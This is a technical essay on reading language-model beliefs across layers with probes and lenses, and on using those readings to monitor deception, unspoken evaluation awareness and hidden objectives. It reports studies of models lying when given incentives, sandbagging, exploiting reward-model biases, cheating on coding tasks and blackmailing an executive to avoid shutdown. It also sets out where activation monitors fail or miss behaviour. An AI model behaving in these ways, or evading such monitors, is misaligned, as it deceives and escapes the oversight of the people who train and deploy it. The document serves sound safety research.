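Suppose a reading favours the right answer at layer 10 and the wrong one at layer 30. The model's belief may have changed. The score's zero point may have moved. A probe may track the truth early and the coming answer late. Or a trained lens may be forecasting the output from patterns in its training text. Each pair of explanations makes different predictions about some test:

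| Pair | Test | Prediction of the first | Prediction of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief or moved zero point | Score a statement and its negation at both layers | Their order reverses | Both scores move together |
| Changed belief or switch to the coming answer | In the same context, ask something else that depends on the fact | The model reasons from the wrong answer | It reasons from the right one |
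| Changed belief or forecast | Apply a lens that needs no training | The right answer still appears midway | It no longer appears midway |
| Moved zero point or switch to the coming answer | Compute AUROC against the truth where truth and output differ | AUROC stays the same | AUROC falls below 0.5 |
| Moved zero point or forecast | Compare the lens's average output on ordinary text with the model's | The averages differ | The averages match |
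| Switch to the coming answer or forecast | Refit on misleading prompts, a probe to the truth and a lens to the output | The probe shows the right answer at both layers | The lens shows the wrong answer at both layers |

A negative result on some of these tests is inconclusive, because an untrained lens can miss an answer that is there, and averages over ordinary text wouldn't reveal a shift confined to misleading prompts. Even so, in GPT-J the untrained lens showed the early advantage for the right label, so a forecast learned from ordinary text can't explain it. In the models trained with Alice and Bob, the final-layer result fits a switch to the upcoming answer better than a loss of the truth.

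The second test bears most directly on belief. If a user insists that the Danube bypasses Vienna and the model agrees, a researcher can ask in the same conversation which river cruises stop in Vienna. If the model recommends a Danube cruise, it has changed its answer but not the assumption it reasons from. The model might instead be inconsistent, so one such question isn't enough.

A probe trained to predict a model's answers may detect what the model will say rather than what it believes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which sets out to separate a model's beliefs from its written reasoning, trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer. They succeeded from layer 20 to layer 60, even while the question was still being asked. This success doesn't show whether the model believed the answer or was going to give it for another reason.

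### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy criterion requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer. Meeting it doesn't show that the probe reads belief, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable dataset. The probe might also be tracking whether the model is about to answer correctly. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted this in *LLM Microscope* from activations at the first output token, and were right about 75% of the time.

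Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be consistent with each other. A model that strongly believes a statement should disbelieve its negation, and rewording the statement shouldn't change the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts, and found that accuracy dropped to 40–60% on negated sentences.

The uniformity condition requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If truth lies along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for animals, the representation is not uniform. The use condition requires the model to use the state as a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by pushing the state from "true" towards "false" and checking whether the model's performance gets worse.

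A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy can detect another kind well in one model and poorly in another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in on a fact and when it gives in on an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.91 and 0.61. A layer curve for "sycophancy" in Llama could therefore look quite different depending on which kind the researcher used to train the probe.

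Late-override studies mostly show that the readings are accurate, and some also give evidence that the model uses the information being read. Halawi and colleagues have the best evidence that the model uses the components they identified, but those components carry the wrong labels rather than the supposed belief.

### Probes trained on coherence alone

If beliefs are coherent, a researcher might find them without knowing any right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. It adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction whose two probabilities, $p_+$ and $p_-$, minimise

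$$\left(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.1$, the loss is 0.01, and it stays 0.01 if the two values are swapped. The method therefore doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". When researchers refit it at every layer, the sign can flip between layers for reasons unrelated to the model, and a statement's score will jump from high to low. They need a few labelled statements, or a match with the neighbouring layer, to set the sign.

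Mallen and colleagues found that CCS rarely followed Bob's output, which is an advantage over probes trained on labels. But in Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the performance gap when all the questions shared one template and none of it when the wording varied. Logistic regression on the same kind of paired inputs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement is factually correct raised CCS back to 52%.

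Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested CCS at every layer of 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements. Some pairs differed only by the word "not", while others expressed opposing views in different words. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

$$\mathrm{CI} = p_+\,\bar p_+ + p_-\,\bar p_-$$

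where the bars mark the harmful statement. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the "No" probabilities are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting its opposite, and is ideally close to zero. It is also zero if all four probabilities are 0.5, so neither measure means much at a layer where the probe can't separate the statements.

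At many layers, CCS couldn't separate true statements from false ones. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it reached 62.5% accuracy at 52.4% of layers and 75% accuracy at only 28%. In smaller models, it reached those accuracies at 19% and 1.6% of layers. At layers where CCS fails, a low score for a statement isn't evidence that the model disbelieves it, because the probe isn't measuring the difference between true and false there.

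As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, while switching between the two kinds of pair changed it by only 0.073. So where the probe works, it seems to respond to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word. But the statements concern stereotypes and other harmful claims, so the direction may represent offensiveness or social approval as easily as belief.

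### Whether a single layer can hold a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity across subjects, not across depth. They mention work by Marks and Tegmark in which probes for more complex logical sentences did better at later layers. A model may have to assess "A" and "B" before it can assess "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein think a method that probed the right layer for each kind of sentence could count as highly uniform, even if the beliefs were in different layers.

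That seems right for finding beliefs, but to follow one sentence from layer 10 to layer 30, the researcher also has to apply one decoding scheme to both layers or justify the translation between two schemes. Otherwise, saying "the belief changed" only means that two instruments gave different readings. The comparison therefore requires uniformity across depth, but a model could have beliefs without it.

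One can reasonably argue that a single layer holds a belief. The activations at one layer, across all token positions, determine everything the later layers compute from that text, so changing them can change the answer. If a state at layer 20 is accurate, coherent and uniform, and the later layers rely on it, it meets the four conditions as well as any other part of the network could.

The case against is stronger when the claim is that the model changed its mind. Layers 10 and 30 are stages in working out one response. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 and thinks "60" on the way to 102 hasn't believed that the answer was 60. The standard account of belief change also involves new evidence. After learning $E$, a rational agent moves from $P_0$ to $P_1 = P_0(\cdot \mid E)$. Nothing new enters the prompt between two layers, although attention brings in information from other positions. When the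 model generates its next token, it can attend to information from every layer at the earlier positions, so what it retains about a statement isn't located at one depth.

Comparing token positions avoids some of these difficulties, because the researcher can keep the layer and the lens fixed while the model processes new text. Feng and colleagues did this by dividing each chain of reasoning into ten parts. When the model had given the sycophantic answer without reasoning and the unbiased answer with it, the lens scores moved from the sycophantic answer to the unbiased one as the reasoning went on. Sorting the cases by those two answers largely fixes where each curve starts and ends, so the informative part is the path between them. The lens still forecasts an answer, but the model has now processed new text that could have changed its belief.

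## Using readings from several layers to monitor deception and goals

A monitor for deception only has to flag deceptive responses more often than honest ones, so its developer doesn't have to settle whether a layer can hold a belief. Whether scores must be comparable between layers depends on how the developer uses them.

| Use of the scores | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| One probe at one layer, with its own threshold | Scores at that layer behave in use as they did in testing |
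| A classifier that takes scores from several layers | The labelled examples resemble the responses met in use |
| One threshold for every layer | Scalar invariance between layers, plus equal error variances if false-alarm rates have to match |
| Following a score's rise or fall through depth | Scalar invariance between layers |

Suppose honest responses have an average score of 0 at layer 20 and 1 at layer 40, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest responses at layer 20 and 9% at layer 40. A monitor that reads only one layer has the same rise in false positives, from 1% to 9%, if honest responses score one point higher in real use than they did in testing. Its scores therefore need to be comparable between settings, though not between layers.

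Setting each layer's threshold at the score that only 1% of honest responses exceed gives every layer the same false-alarm rate. But a response that scores at the threshold isn't equally suspicious at every layer, because deceptive responses may score far above the threshold at one layer and barely reach it at another.

A classifier combines the scores with learned weights:

$$z = c + \sum_\ell w_\ell s_\ell$$

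The layers don't need a common scale, because if the scores at layer 30 were twice as large, training could halve their weight. How the scores vary together does matter. Scores from neighbouring layers are often nearly equal, and training may give them large weights of opposite sign, such as 5 and −4.8. If the scores with the negative weight fall by 0.5 in real use and the others stay the same, $z$ rises by 2.4, even though the responses are no more deceptive. The developer therefore needs labelled examples that resemble real use, which are hard to get for deception.

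### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers can easily collect lies by telling a model to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, trained probes on such data and tested them in scenarios, such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes trained on instructed deception also detect spontaneous deception, and the reverse, at five layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

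Each prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave out relevant information. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave an incentive instead of an instruction. In one case, the model compiles safety logs for a factory and learns that reporting a worker's injury will bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. A second language model judged which of the responses in the spontaneous set were deceptive.

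The table gives balanced accuracy on response tokens, which is the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest responses. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response tokens | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
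| Spontaneous, response tokens | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Spontaneous, response tokens | Instructed | 0.870 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

A developer who tested the probes only on instructed deception would have no reason to prefer any of the five layers. On spontaneous deception, however, a probe at one layer can do no better than guessing while a probe at another reaches 87% accuracy. This suggests that equally accurate probes can detect different things. Every deceptive response in the instructed data follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe can get a perfect score there by detecting the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous prompts.

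The comparison is flawed, though, because the perfect scores come from probes trained on response tokens, while the transfer scores in the second row come from probes trained on the last prompt token. Luikham doesn't report how accurate the last-prompt-token probes are on instructed deception.

The probes trained on spontaneous deception allow a fairer comparison. At layers 25 and 30, they are almost equally accurate on spontaneous deception, at 0.914 and 0.922, but they score 0.820 and 0.980 on instructed deception. These figures come from a single random seed. At layer 35, the one layer where Luikham repeated the test, all three seeds gave 0.980.

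A misplaced threshold could explain much of the variation between layers. Let $D$ be 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one, let $I$ be 1 if the prompt told the model to deceive, and suppose that

$$s = aD + bI, \qquad a + b = 1$$

In the instructed data $D = I$, so the scores are 0 and 1 and training puts the threshold at 0.5. In the spontaneous data $I = 0$, and a deceptive response scores $a$. At a layer where $a = 0.4$, the probe classifies every response as honest and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. At a layer where $a = 0.6$, its balanced accuracy is 1. The AUROC is 1 at both layers because deceptive responses always score higher than honest ones. A small difference in what the probes detect can therefore change balanced accuracy from chance level to perfect.

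A probe that puts every response in one class would score exactly 0.500, which is the score at layers 20 and 25. Luikham warns that balanced accuracy can hide such a collapse. AUROCs at those layers would show whether the probe also fails to rank the responses correctly. If it doesn't, moving the threshold would fix most of the problem.

Label noise is a less likely explanation because it would affect every layer. In a check of 120 responses, the judge agreed with a human on fabrication 85% of the time and on omission 82%. Such errors could keep a probe's measured accuracy on spontaneous deception below 1.

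A further test at layer 35 avoids the mismatch between token positions. Luikham trained probes on instructed responses to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. The probes classified every instructed response correctly. They also identified 99.5% of honest responses, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Their accuracy on instructed deception was therefore a poor predictor of their accuracy on spontaneous deception.

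The best token position for detecting deception also differed from the best one for steering it. Probes for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 at the last prompt token, yet directions from that token worked best for steering. Adding the instructed fabrication direction at layers 19 to 32 raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Successful steering at a position is therefore not enough reason to choose it for monitoring.

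### Transfer to other kinds of lie

Choosing a promising layer doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where an earlier analysis had found the best transfer between kinds of deception. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill's team and tested it on three other datasets from the same source. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

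To find out what limited the probe, they trained probes on subsets of the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, which are the directions along which those activations varied most. They learned all the probes' weights from role-playing data, but one method of choosing components also used labels from the test domain.

| Input to the probe | Insider trading, harder dataset | Sandbagging |
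|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 14 components chosen using test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The role-playing data could therefore have produced a much better probe, but ordinary training didn't find it. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation.

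The language model chose the 19 components by looking at the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describing the contrast, and rating how well it would carry over to other settings. Choosing components this way closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging, so a developer without labelled sandbagging data would still have a weak monitor. Yoo and Skapars tested only one layer, and the useful components might be different at other layers.

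*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports better transfer, but the results depend heavily on how different the new lies are. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, probes trained on lies about one of three subjects (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. Across layers, the AUROC for transfer from geography to science never fell below 0.965. But every lie followed the same role-playing template and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have detected the template, which could be readable at any depth.

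Nyoma then added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. To compare models with different coordinates, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts.

Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to control for prompt length, which changed some of the results between model families. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning honest answers now almost always scored higher than lies. The original probe may have relied on length, or Phi-3 may react unusually to the filler. In all of these tests, the lies came from prompts that instructed the model to deceive.

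*Rift* also proposes a score that combines many layers. At each layer, it takes the matrix of activations over all tokens and computes the share of its singular values that lies outside the largest eight:

$$\mathrm{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

A higher value means that a few directions describe the activations less completely. Nyoma averages the value over layers and, given an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, labels the one with the higher average as the lie. The label was correct for every pair in the main experiments. The layers don't need a common zero point for this comparison, because any constant offset at a layer is the same for both answers and cancels when their averages are compared.

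A deployed monitor seldom has an honest answer to compare with. Without such a comparison, the smallest Qwen model's factual errors scored an average of 0.208 and its honest answers 0.176, so the score partly reflected uncertainty.

Another of Nyoma's measures counts how many different words the logit lens ranks first across the upper layers. In a GPT-2 model trained to lie when a trigger appeared, this count separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92. The count can detect lies whatever causes the top word to change. Showing that the model's own prediction changed more often when it lied would also require ruling out changes caused by the lens.

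### Detecting unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually check for this by having another model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

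To check whether activations reveal more, researchers need to know which prompts a model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation from the model's reasoning, but the model still added the symbol.

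When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, the organism put the symbol on 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. When the system prompt also said that the organism was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. The symbol is an imperfect label, because it appeared more often on prompts that the original model had called test-like (a correlation of 0.42) but not on those where the original model had suspected the user of testing it (−0.09).

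The team tried ten linear probes. Four came from contrasting prompts, such as "You are interacting with a real user" and "You are interacting with an AI evaluator". Six came from sentences in the original model's reasoning that did or didn't mention a test. For each probe at each of 11 token positions, the team chose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out reasoning from the original model, then applied the probe to the organism at that layer.

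Just before the reasoning began, the chosen layers ranged from 5 to 57 in a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 63. One probe used layer 63 at the start of the user's message, layer 14 just before the reasoning, and layer 36 a quarter of the way through it. This doesn't affect the AUROCs, because each is calculated by ranking prompts at a single layer. But a plot of that probe's raw scores over the conversation would mix changes in the model with changes of layer.

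The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation disposes a model to say. The team used it to compute 22 scores based on lists of words about evaluation and deployment. They averaged each score over layers 24 to 58, the band where *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* would place abstract concepts. Because they fixed the band in advance, they couldn't pick layers that happened to give good results. A constant offset at one layer doesn't change how the average ranks prompts, but layers where the scores vary more have more influence on the average.

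They also tested activation oracles, copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each instrument just before the reasoning began.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' prompts) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
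| Triggers (harmful tasks with test cues) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the instruments is reliable. Even these medians are probably too high, because the team chose the best of many versions using the test data. The activation oracle had only a small lead over a model without the oracle training, which had a median of 0.580 when the team chose the best of the same 18 scores.

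The BBH results deserve the least weight because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

The instruments may also have failed because the team fitted them to the original model, and fine-tuning can change the direction that represents a property. Refitting them to the organism would test this, but a refitted probe might detect only that the model was about to write "§".

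An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a stronger reason to care about such readings. Gurnee and colleagues placed the model in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When they removed the lens's directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. They removed these directions throughout the middle layers, so the result supports monitoring those layers but doesn't show which one is best.

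### Hidden objectives

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the Jacobian lens to two models that researchers had deliberately trained to have particular objectives or habits. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to train it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there for a baseline model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared in the logit lens's readings of the model with the hidden objective at the same positions.

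The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while the baseline showed almost none. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewarded cheating, then made them more common, and safety training later made them less common.

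The lens can therefore show that something unusual is active in a model, but the words alone don't show that it is a goal. A model trained on many documents about cheating might represent the topic without intending to cheat. The researchers also knew the objective when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice "reward" among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

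Gurnee and colleagues warn that some misaligned cognition may not appear in the lens. A behaviour that training has made automatic may bypass the representations the lens detects, and the lens may miss a plan whose central concept has no single-word name. They therefore don't claim that a clean reading shows a model is safe.

### Raising the alarm if any layer does

To avoid choosing a layer, a developer might take the maximum score over all layers, or raise the alarm whenever any layer crosses its threshold. This catches deception that shows up at different depths in different responses, but it also gives every honest response many chances to trigger a false alarm. With 40 independent layers, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the overall rate is

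$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{40} \approx 0.33$$

Layers of one network aren't independent, because each adds to the same residual stream. If one layer gives an honest response an unusually high score, its neighbours probably do too, so false alarms tend to occur together. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and every pair of layers has a correlation of $\rho$. The overall rate is then

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\Phi\left(\frac{2.33 - \sqrt{\rho}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{40}\right]$$

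where $Z$ is a standard normal variable representing what the layers share.

| Correlation between layers | Honest responses flagged by at least one of 40 layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the false-alarm rate is about four times that of a single layer. In a real network, neighbouring layers usually correlate more than distant ones, so the developer should measure the overall false-alarm rate on honest responses. Checking every token as well as every layer raises this rate further.

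False alarms matter most when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. If a single-layer monitor catches 90% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 8% of its alarms are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 33%, about 0.3% would be correct, even if the monitor caught every deceptive response.

A fair test compares the combined monitor with the best single layer at the same overall false-alarm rate. If the developer uses the maximum score across layers, they should first standardise the scores at each layer using honest responses. Otherwise the layers with the highest or most variable scores will cause most of the alarms. The developer then sets the threshold so that the maximum exceeds it for 1% of a separate set of honest responses.

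Combining readings across layers also inflates claims about how much a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of unrelated words and counted those that the Jacobian lens ranked in its top 25. About six words reached the top 25 in at least one layer, but only one or two did so in any given layer.

### What laboratories rely on

Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more work into monitoring activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team has moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI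 has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one method for reading activations. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method to find cases where the model represented its situation as an evaluation but didn't mention this in its output, and checked the findings with other methods. Explaining a single activation doesn't require a common scale between layers, but the explanation can still be wrong because training rewards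 accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. By that standard, a monitor can succeed without an explanation of how a property changes with depth, as long as it works on the behaviour that occurs in deployment.

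The tools for reading layers are also changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens, which divides each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians into one map. It found intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. Developers can substitute it directly for the Jacobian lens, but they should recalculate any thresholds and word counts, because the two lenses can rank words differently for the same activation.

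### What to report

A report on a monitor that uses several layers should include:

- The exact model, checkpoint, token positions and version of the probe or lens, and whether the researchers froze or refitted it at each layer.
- The data they used to choose the layers, and how many combinations of layer, position and instrument they tried.
- Results at every layer on a kind of deception absent from the training data, with AUROCs and separate error rates for honest and deceptive responses.
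- The effect on each layer's score of changing an irrelevant feature, such as prompt length.
- The rule for combining layers and tokens, and its overall false-alarm rate on ordinary use.
- The reference cases and margin of error behind any claim that a score rose or fell between layers.
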